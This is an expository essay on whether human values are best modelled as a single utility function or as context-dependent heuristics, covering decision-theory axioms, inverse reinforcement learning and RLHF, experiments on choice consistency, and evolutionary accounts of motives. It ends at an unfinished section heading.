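# Human Values as Context-Dependent Heuristics or as a Utility Function

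## How machines infer preferences from choices

Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what form a person's values take. On one account, each person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. On rival accounts, a person's values are a collection of learned motives, rules and habits, and the situation determines which of them are active. If someone is generous with friends and tight-fisted at work, proponents of a utility function will look for one set of priorities that explains both behaviors. Proponents of the rival accounts will accept an explanation with two motives that developed separately and that the person never had to reconcile.

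The dispute matters in practice because engineers now build preference learners, which are algorithms that infer what a person wants from choices, demonstrations, ratings or statements. Such an algorithm needs some assumption about the form those wants take, usually that a utility function can describe them.

### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison between options. A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she finds A at least as good as B. If B ≽ A also holds, she is indifferent between them; otherwise, she strictly prefers A. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

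Both conditions are easier to accept for hot drinks than for larger matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She need not think the two losses equally bad; she may have no common measure for them. Against transitivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a buyer who compares cars by whatever feature stands out. She leans to car B over car A because B is at least as fast, and to car C over B because C is at least as safe. But when she compares A and C, she notices their looks and leans to A because it is prettier, so her preferences form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome would answer that if the setting of a comparison changes what she is getting, the description of the option should reflect that, and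 if it changes nothing, her ranking should stay the same.

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, the options can be numbered from worst to best, with equal numbers for ties. Any such numbering is a utility function u, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B (written A ≽ B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 900.

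Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An experimenter offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and raises the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at three chances in four, then with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, u(Bangkok) = ¼·0 + ¾·1 = 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so putting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale.

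This construction takes for granted that she values a lottery at its average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1944 which preferences justify that step. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Besides completeness and transitivity they needed two conditions:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
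- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the ranking alone.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M ⇔ Σₖ pₖ·u(xₖ) ≥ Σₖ qₖ·u(xₖ),

where L yields outcome xₖ with probability pₖ and M yields it with probability qₖ. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit: a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences. In words, anyone who satisfies the four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some number, and nobody who violates one of them can be described that way.

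The theorem applies only if a person's preferences meet all four conditions, and many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and here many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. If u(0) = 0, the first preference implies u(2400) > 0.66·u(2400) + 0.33·u(2500), which simplifies to 0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500). The second implies 0.33·u(2500) > 0.34·u(2400). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. Economists have argued that people come close enough to the four conditions, or would on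 reflection, but the theorem itself doesn't show this.

### From choices to rewards

Judgements of better and worse are private, so revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, defines preference in terms of choices, which others can observe. On this view, to prefer A to B is to choose A over B, or to be disposed to. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who has to choose will choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of preference as a judgement that explains the choice. In the example of the pyramids and the panda, the person will pick one if forced to, and the strict behavioural reading then attributes to her a ranking that by her own account she does not have.

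Inferring preferences from choices appeals to engineers because machines can record choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning researchers adopted from rational choice theory the hope of deriving both what a person prefers and how strongly, more or less directly from behaviour.

Most behaviour is a series of acts, each of which changes what the person can do next. AI researchers describe it with states (the situations a person can be in), actions (the things she can do in each state) and a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. In the model, she acts to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A reward function is thus a utility function specified step by step.

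Suppose a woman walking home reaches a corner one block from her house. If she turns instead of going straight, she reaches a bakery after two blocks, and home is one more block from there. Each block of walking counts as −1 for her, and a loaf counts as +3. Going straight gives a total of −1, and the detour gives −1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 0, so she turns, even though the immediate result is only another block of walking. The total that follows from taking action a in state s is the action's value, written Q(s, a). Here Q(corner, straight on) = −1 and Q(corner, turn) = 0. Someone watching from across the street sees her turn, but not how much she dislikes walking or values the loaf.

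### Noisy choice, forwards and backwards

A model in which people always take the best option breaks down at the first odd choice. The common repair is Boltzmann rationality, a name borrowed from statistical mechanics, in which better options are merely likelier:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c)).

The probability that a person chooses c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the utility of c and β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. When the choice is one step in a series, Q replaces U.

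If someone assigns a utility of 1 to a piece of fruit and 0 to a chocolate bar, then at β = 1 the exponentials are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so she takes the fruit with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. At β = 3 the exponentials are 20.09 and 1, and the probability rises to 95%. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes nearly certain to take the fruit. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the utilities, so fruit at 11 and chocolate at 10 would give the same percentages, as do the two routes home, whose values also differ by 1.

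Her choice of chocolate on the other 27% of days can be interpreted in two ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the econometric and machine-learning traditions and finds that they use nearly the same formula but interpret it differently. Econometricians assume that the person always takes what is best for her at that moment but knows things the observer does not, such as a sudden craving. If these hidden factors follow a particular probability distribution, the result is exactly the Boltzmann rule. An early Bayesian method in machine learning instead treated the same deviations as mistakes. Under the first interpretation, she wanted the chocolate that day, and under the second, she chose it by mistake. This matters for the view that values depend on context, because choices driven by a motive that the situation triggered would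 also be part of that 27%.

A preference learner uses the rule in reverse. Divide the two choice probabilities, take the logarithm, and the exponentials cancel:

β·(U(fruit) − U(chocolate)) = ln(P(fruit) / P(chocolate)).

From a record of 100 lunches, 73 of them with fruit, an algorithm computes ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, which matches the gap of about 1. With 95 fruit lunches, it gets ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94. The algorithm can recover only β times the gap, not β and the gap separately, which is one of several limits on what choices can reveal.

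A learner that has seen only a few lunches can start from rival hypotheses, such as that fruit is worth 1 and chocolate 0, or the reverse, and apply Bayes' rule. If the two are equally likely at first and β = 1, each fruit lunch multiplies the odds that she favours fruit by about 0.73/0.27, or e ≈ 2.72. The probability that she favours fruit is 73% after one fruit lunch and 95% after three, and it falls to 88% if she picks chocolate on the fourth day. Both hypotheses assume that she has a fixed utility function, so no pattern of lunches, however erratic, can raise the probability that she has none.

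### Four methods built on the same step

Inverse planning is a model of how an observer infers another person's goals by asking which goals would make the observed actions a sensible plan. An observer watching the woman at the corner might start with even odds on two hypotheses, that a loaf is worth 3 to her and that it is worth nothing. If she wants bread, the detour is better than the direct route by 1, and she takes it with probability 73%. If she does not, the detour is worse by 2, and the probability is 12%. Seeing her turn therefore raises his probability that she wants bread from 50% to 86%, well before she reaches the bakery.

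Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, does this on a larger scale and without a short list of goals. The programmer names features that might matter, such as blocks walked, hills and loaves, and the algorithm estimates the weight of each in the reward function. Ng and Russell searched for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and their version, maximum-entropy IRL, leads to the Boltzmann rule. It starts with a guess at the weights and computes how a noisily rational person with those weights would behave. It then compares the total of each feature in the predicted behaviour with the total in the real behaviour, raises the weights of features that real people accumulated more of, and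 repeats until the totals match.

Inferring preferences from choices can work very well. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's group predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Google Maps has since fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, improving global route quality by 16–24%. These successes support the utility-function view, but most people choosing a route trade off the same few things: traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Fitting one reward function to a driver's routes is therefore weak evidence that a single function also covers her routes, her friendships and her job.

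In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment, and both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine's best policy is to treat the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward function and to act on what it has inferred so far. Suppose a machine fetches lunch, where the right snack is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first reduces the reward by 0.1. After seeing the person choose fruit at one lunch, it assigns a 73% probability to fruit being the right snack. Fetching fruit is then worth 0.73 on average and asking is worth 0.9, assuming a truthful answer, so the machine asks. After three such lunches, fetching fruit is worth 0.95 on average, so the machine fetches it without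 asking. This readiness to ask is a large part of the proposal's appeal, and it follows from the machine's uncertainty about a reward function that the model assumes exists.

Learning from ratings is the method behind much of the training of chatbots, where it goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Engineers then train a neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

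P(rater picks x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))),

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β folded into the scores. If raters pick x 73% of the time, the scores should differ by about 1. After many thousands of comparisons the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but keeps the comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group both methods with IRL: all of them take for granted that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The rating methods usually add a stretch of their own, since the comparisons come from many raters and the scores from one function.

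### How widespread the assumption is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, treats those values. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, then kept the 94 that discuss value alignment more than in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% use utility maximisation, whether or not they mention it. Only 9% base values on principles. A few of the papers take a different view. Poddar and colleagues, for example, conclude that human preferences depend on hidden user context and do not come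 from a single utility function.

The percentages need some discounting because Smart and colleagues, who openly criticise the utility framework, selected and annotated the papers themselves. The annotators agreed on 84% of answers about utility maximisation but on only 75% about whether a paper defines values. For the latter question, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22, though kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same answer. The sampling is a bigger problem. All four starting papers concern training AI systems on human feedback, mostly ratings, so the papers that cite them lean the same way. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising because utility maximisation is built into the method. The study is good evidence that research on learning from feedback assumes utility maximisation and seldom discusses it, but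 much weaker evidence about alignment research at large.

### What the procedure might miss

Suppose a man always chooses fruit in the canteen at work and chocolate at the cinema, and goes to each equally often. An algorithm that pools 100 of his choices counts 50 of each, so it estimates his preference for fruit over chocolate as ln(50/50) = 0, which means indifference. It then predicts a 50% chance that he will choose fruit in either place, although he always does at work and never does at the cinema.

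A defender of utility functions can reply, as Broome does about the cars, that chocolate at the cinema is a different outcome from chocolate at work. With outcomes described properly, one function fits every choice the man has made. Someone who favors heuristics can accept this and still object that if each new place needs its own entry, the function is only a list of what he does where. Such a list can't predict his choices in a place where nobody has observed him. The defender needs a function with few enough terms, and stable enough ones, to carry over from the canteen and the cinema to a train or a wedding. Every method described above will return a function whether or not one like this exists, so its output alone doesn't show that one does.

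## The case for a single utility function

The best-known argument that a person's preferences should fit a utility function starts from what can happen to her if they don't. The car buyer with cyclic preferences prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She owns A, and a dealer offers to swap it for B if she adds €100. She agrees because she likes B enough to pay that much. He then offers her C for B at the same price, and after that A for C. She ends up with her old car and €300 less. Because her preferences haven't changed, the dealer can start again. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

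An obvious reply is that she would foresee the loss. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the third offer, when she would pay to swap C for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and €300 poorer. Refusing it would leave her with B and €100 poorer, which she prefers. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up paying €100 for a car she likes better than her old one.

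The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in 2000 with a more persistent dealer, who visits three times however she responds and always offers the next car in the cycle after the one she holds. She will accept on the last visit, whichever car she holds. On the second visit, she can therefore expect to end up two cars further along the cycle if she accepts and one car further if she refuses. She likes the later car enough to pay for it, so she accepts. On the first visit, accepting will bring her back to A after three payments, while refusing will leave her with C after two. She prefers A to C by more than €100, so she accepts and loses €300, even though she foresaw every step.

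The money pump gives a person a good reason to remove a cycle from her preferences when she finds one. It is weaker evidence about the preferences people actually have, since a real buyer whose attention shifts from speed to looks may well notice after one round of trades and refuse to continue. The argument also applies only to cycles, and whether a person who can't rank two options risks a similar loss is a separate dispute.

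### Behaving as if

Many economists defend the utility function as a summary of choices that need not correspond to anything in the chooser's mind. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that one can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations for the balls' paths before each stroke. The player doesn't do this, but he plays as if he did. On this view, shoppers' use of rules of thumb is no objection, provided the rules lead to roughly the same purchases as maximising utility would, as they might if the rules make good use of limited time.

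Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, still call it "wildly successful" as theoretical presuppositions go. Its main advantage over a record of past behaviour is that economists can use it to predict behaviour in circumstances nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had hardly varied, so economists had no record of how people behaved under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and computed what the same people would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol makes most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. These simulated results depend on preferences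 staying the same when the tax changes.

The "as if" defence is too permissive, because it can accommodate far more than the man who eats fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema. If we assign a utility of 1 to the full history of what a person did in her life and 0 to every other history, she has maximised her utility function perfectly, whatever she did.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, write utility as a function U(x₁, x₂; ω), where the experimenter can observe x₁ and x₂ but not ω, which could be something like a reference point in the chooser's mind. If ω stays fixed, the person's choices among the observable things remain consistent. If ω changes, the person's preferences can reverse. A theorist who may pick a new ω after each choice can therefore fit any behaviour, and so cannot predict any. The claim that someone has a utility function has content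 only if the theorist decides in advance what counts as an outcome.

### How consistent people are

Choi and colleagues decided in advance what would count as the outcome of a choice. They gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel 25 rounds of a task in which the participant divides a budget between two accounts at an exchange rate that varies by round. At the end, the computer picks one round and one of the two accounts at random, with equal chances, and pays the participant €0.25 for each point in that account. The outcome is the number of points in each account, and nothing else about the situation counts.

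Suppose that in one round a participant's budget would buy 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture, and she takes 20 and 40. In another round the rates are reversed and she takes 40 and 20. Each time, the allocation she chose in the other round would have cost only 80% of her budget. She has therefore picked each allocation when the other was cheaper, and no utility function that favours more points can produce both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a participant's choices contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other allocations, some utility function fits all of them. If her choices do contain contradictions, the experimenters shrink the budgets in their calculations until the contradictions vanish, and her score is the fraction of the budget left, which is 0.8 in this example.

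The average score was 0.881, so the typical participant came fairly close to maximising some utility function. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, a stricter test. In the Dutch sample, households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and occupation. This is the study's best evidence for the utility view, because it suggests that inconsistent choices reflect a lack of skill. If those choices came from a second set of values, it would be odd for them to be associated with less wealth.

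But a high score doesn't show that the choices make sense. Someone who always puts everything into the first account scores a perfect 1, even though that account is often the more expensive one. The two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so swapping them should make no difference to a sensible chooser. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice to the data, the average score fell to 0.733.

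A high score doesn't rule out heuristics either. A participant who splits her points equally in every round also scores 1. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, in which case their choices may not reveal their true preferences. So the experiment can't distinguish a utility function from a good rule of thumb. It also covers only one task, whereas the rival accounts mostly predict inconsistency between situations.

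### Whether people want to be consistent

A defender of a single utility function can attribute the remaining inconsistencies to error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* by asking the people who made the inconsistent choices. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, could accept a rule that would choose for them or keep the choice for themselves. The rule for transitivity, for example, was that if you choose A over B and B over C, the experimenter will choose A over C for you. Participants accepted six standard axioms about 85% of the time, and deliberately perverse versions, such as one that would pick C over A, only about 10% of the time.

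Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The experimenters showed each participant where her choices conflicted with the axioms she had accepted, and let her change the choice, drop the axiom, or leave the conflict unresolved. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they warn against concluding that violations are mistakes in general.

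Later work suggests that the answer depends on the axiom. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that people who broke transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives corrected themselves more often than people who broke one of the perverse rules. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if you pick A from A, B and C, you still pick A when C is gone. The difference was not reliable for the other four axioms, including the independence axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern need. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up, participants who broke that axiom changed their choices to comply 31% of the time, exactly as often as those who broke its perverse version. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the effect at a smaller size. On average, people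 corrected 21% of their violations of the real axiom and 7% of their violations of the perverse one.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the perverse rules had made the real ones look good. They left out the perverse rules and let every participant review all the relevant choices, whether or not she had accepted the axiom. They also picked lotteries that might give a person a reason to break the axiom. In one pair, both lotteries pay €30 with a probability of 20%. The first also pays €9 with a probability of 42%, the second with a probability of 38%, and otherwise they pay nothing. The first has better odds, but the same random number determines both payouts, and there is a 20% chance that the first will pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads regretting that outcome may choose the second.

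Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and declined to follow the axiom. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, but not for the rule against choosing a plainly worse lottery. Because the lotteries were picked to provoke regret, the 70% figure doesn't estimate how often violations are intentional in everyday life. But the result weakens the idea that people who break the axioms will generally agree, on reflection, that they made a mistake.

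A defender could answer that getting nothing when one could have had €30 is worse than simply getting nothing. If regret counts as part of the outcome, these people may have a utility function. This reply is fair if the theorist specifies how much regret counts before seeing the choices, because the prediction can then turn out to be wrong.

### A common scale in the brain

Some neuroscientists have looked for a utility function in the brain. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled thirteen brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, rose with how much people valued an option, across different kinds of reward. They interpreted this activity as a common scale the brain uses to compare unlike things, much as economic theory would predict. If they are right, a person choosing between a snack and some cash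 compares something like a single number for each.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv objected in 2021 that brain activity can rise with value without representing it. A highly valued option is also likely to hold a person's attention, for example, and make them readier to act. Hayden and Niv argued that people and animals could choose well without computing a value for each option, by using heuristics or by learning directly which action to take in each situation. A brain that learned this way could still produce signals that correlate with value, because successful actions tend to lead to valued things.

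The imaging results are what one would expect if there were a common scale, but they are also compatible with Hayden and Niv's alternative. They matter less to anyone who accepts Friedman's view, since brain scans can neither support nor undermine a theory that makes no claims about the mind.

### From a utility function to a reward function

Even if a person does have a utility function, inverse reinforcement learning needs something more specific: a number for each step she takes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when such numbers exist. They start with preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, there is a utility u for every history. It is then easy to define a reward for each step t, as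 the amount by which it raises the utility of the history h that came before it:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The rewards add up to the right total, but each one depends on everything that has happened so far, so computing it takes a complete memory of the past. Preference learners usually want a reward that depends only on the current step. For that, Bowling and colleagues prove, the preferences must meet a fifth condition. For any step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B,

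u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)).

In words, adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the gap between them but never widen or reverse it. The utility of a history breaks down into steps if and only if all five conditions hold: u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h). The woman walking home past the bakery fits this pattern, with γ equal to 1 throughout. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They too found that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition than a sum in which each step can rescale what follows.

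Ordinary preferences can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a man prefers pasta to salad for dinner, but prefers salad if he had pasta for lunch. His preference between the two dinners depends on the earlier meal, so no reward assigned to each meal on its own can describe what he wants.

Limits cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi driver wants to earn as much as possible, provided that her average safety score is at least 0. Route A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and route B earns 3 with a score of −1, so she prefers A. Now suppose she tosses a coin, driving her chosen route on heads and route C, which earns 0 with a score of +1, on tails. With A, she averages earnings of 0.5 and a safety score of 0.5. With B, she averages 1.5 and 0. Both combinations meet the limit, so she now prefers the one with B. Mixing the same third option into both choices has reversed her preference, which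 independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages don't always reduce to a single reward.

They argue that people can violate the axioms and still have coherent goals, because a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour with which she pursues them. Their theorem assumes that the goals can be stated rationally, so evidence of clumsy choices doesn't refute it. But whether human goals meet that assumption remains open, and a preference learner can observe only the behaviour.

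The man's taste for variety is easier to accommodate. If we count "pasta after pasta" as a different step from "pasta after salad", we can again give each step a reward that fits his preferences. Broome treated the cars the same way. The drawback is that the more of the past each step has to include, the closer the reward comes to the trivial one that depends on his whole history. But if a modeller says beforehand that only the previous meal matters, a week of the man's dinners could refute the claim.

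## Evolved motives and the goal of fitness

Evolutionary biology suggests a candidate for what people maximise. Everyone's ancestors reproduced, and natural selection favoured the inherited traits that helped them do so. People might therefore behave as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Biologists call this kind of success fitness, the average number of offspring that animals of a given design produce. Inclusive fitness also counts the help they give to their relatives' reproduction, because relatives carry many of the same genes.

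### Acting as if to maximise fitness

Researchers in human behavioural ecology work out which behaviour would leave a person with the most descendants in her circumstances, and compare it with what people actually do. They need not assume that anyone thinks about genes, just as Friedman did not assume that billiards players solve equations.

The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that a single rule, such as "rear as many children to maturity as you can", could produce very different customs in different places. This would explain much of the variation in behaviour across contexts while still assuming a single goal. A herder and a clerk would live differently because following the same rule would require different things in their circumstances.

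Such a model can predict family size. Suppose a farming mother can expect 75% of her children to reach adulthood if she has four, 60% if she has six and 40% if she has eight. She would raise 3, 3.6 or 3.2 adults, so the model predicts she will have six. If harvests improve and the survival rates rise to 90%, 80% and 70%, the totals become 3.6, 4.8 and 5.6, and the model predicts eight. A fuller model also counts grandchildren, since children who inherit too little land may never marry.

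Models of this kind work best in societies without modern economies. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, report that richer men had more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. They also cite some disputed evidence that family sizes there come close to maximising fitness. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence of a trade-off between having many children and having children who themselves reproduce. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next pregnancy.

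### Carrying out adaptations

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved some recurring problem for an animal's ancestors. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argued that calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the past, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today.

Sugar is the standard example because its supply has changed so much. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a 2007 blog post by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how taste buds directed people fifty thousand years ago towards sugar and fat, then the scarcest and most important foods. People in rich countries now have more calories than they need, but the same taste buds. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate, and they like it for the same reason their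 ancestors liked fruit. As the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out, if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Yudkowsky took his title from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness itself. One of their reasons is that organisms cannot observe fitness when it matters. *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) gives the example of a six-month-old whose body might devote 12% or 14% of its energy to the immune system. The difference could affect whether she has a child at 42, but nothing her body can detect at six months indicates which is better. Selection could favour only designs that responded to cues that had been associated with reproductive success in the past, such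 as sweetness, sexual arousal and relief from pain. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that if people maximise anything, it is these cues.

The argument is stronger against an exact calculation of fitness than against a rough one. A couple today can easily see that having six children will probably leave them more descendants than having two. But their ancestors knew nothing about genes, so they had no goal of genetic fitness for selection to act on, and learning biology does not by itself change the motives that selection did produce.

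Children in Israeli kibbutzim grew up in small groups with unrelated children of the same age, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual attraction. For most of human history, the children someone grew up with were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In a kibbutz, it ruled out suitable partners. A behavioural ecologist would look for some present advantage in avoiding them, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides object that researchers can always find an advantage if they are allowed to keep adding circumstances. Choi and colleagues give their theorist the same excessive freedom, to pick a new hidden factor after each choice.

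This account seems to favour the view that values are many separate motives, since selection could have produced a different one for each recurring problem. Tooby and Cosmides go further and describe emotions as modes that reorganise a person's priorities to suit a situation. A person may find hurting someone very unpleasant when she is calm and satisfying when she is angry. Yet they also think the mind must rank its motives when they conflict, as when a hungry animal meets a predator, and that it assigns pleasant or unpleasant weights to acts so that it can compare whole courses of action. A defender of utility functions could take those weights as a common scale, with anger and hunger among its inputs. The evolutionary argument therefore counts heavily against fitness as the single goal, but much less against a single scale.

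### Falling birth rates

Where conditions resemble those of the past, fitness maximisers and people carrying out adaptations should behave alike. Modern birth rates help distinguish the two. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that in most European countries, fertility fell from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three between the late nineteenth century and about 1970, while living standards rose. The model of the farming mother predicts the opposite. Liu and Lummaa (2013) trace biologists' interest in the problem to Daniel Vining, who observed in 1986 that high-status families in such societies did not use their extra resources to have more children.

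A behavioural ecologist could reasonably reply that parents with fewer children can spend more on each, so if wealth and education pass down the generations, a small family might eventually have more descendants than a large one. Testing this takes records over several generations, which Goodman and colleagues obtained in Sweden. They started with 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and studied 13,672 people after losing some to missing records and emigration. They used national registers to identify these people's descendants up to the end of 2009.

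Small families gave children a better start. Compared with people who grew up in families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, after allowing for the parents' social position and other circumstances at birth. They were also much more likely to go to university. The advantage was largest in families of high social position. It faded over the generations but lasted to the original parents' great-grandchildren. The original parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

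To find out whether the advantage paid off in descendants, Goodman and colleagues estimated the fitness of each person in the cohort as

F = Σ rᵢ·vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the person's living descendants, rᵢ is the share of genes that descendant i has from the person (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on), and vᵢ is the number of further children the descendant can expect, given his or her age, sex and existing children. A grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children thus adds ¼ × 1.6 = 0.4, while a child who is past having children adds nothing.

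Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average. Estimated fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84, and did not level off even in the largest families. If a small family were the better long-term strategy, estimated fitness would have peaked at a moderate number of children and then fallen. Wealthier lineages did no better in the long run, and their great-grandchildren had fewer children by 2009, mainly because each generation had started its families later.

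This is strong evidence that these people were not maximising fitness, though the study was observational. People who had many children may have been healthier or had more support, so a couple who stopped at two might have had fewer descendants from six children than those people did. The fitness estimates also assume that Swedish birth and death rates would stay at their 2009 levels, and the cohort comes from one hospital in a country with an unusually generous welfare state. An inherited advantage could still increase fitness in some later catastrophe. But 1.7 children is far below any optimum the data allow.

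One hypothesis for why people have so few children is that evolved motives only ensured that people had sex, and contraception separated sex from reproduction. That is surely part of the explanation, but birth rates began to fall decades before the contraceptive pill. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposes that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance these against family size, because wealth and status used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, nearly every child survives, but parents can still spend almost without limit on a child's education.

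An adaptationist can invent a past motive for any present behaviour, much as a behavioural ecologist can invent a present advantage. Kaplan's hypothesis is better because it predicts that small families will make children richer without making them more fertile, and Goodman and colleagues found this pattern beyond the first generation. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies are unlikely to maximise fitness, which may be one reason they long preferred to study smaller societies.

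### What one glass of juice reveals

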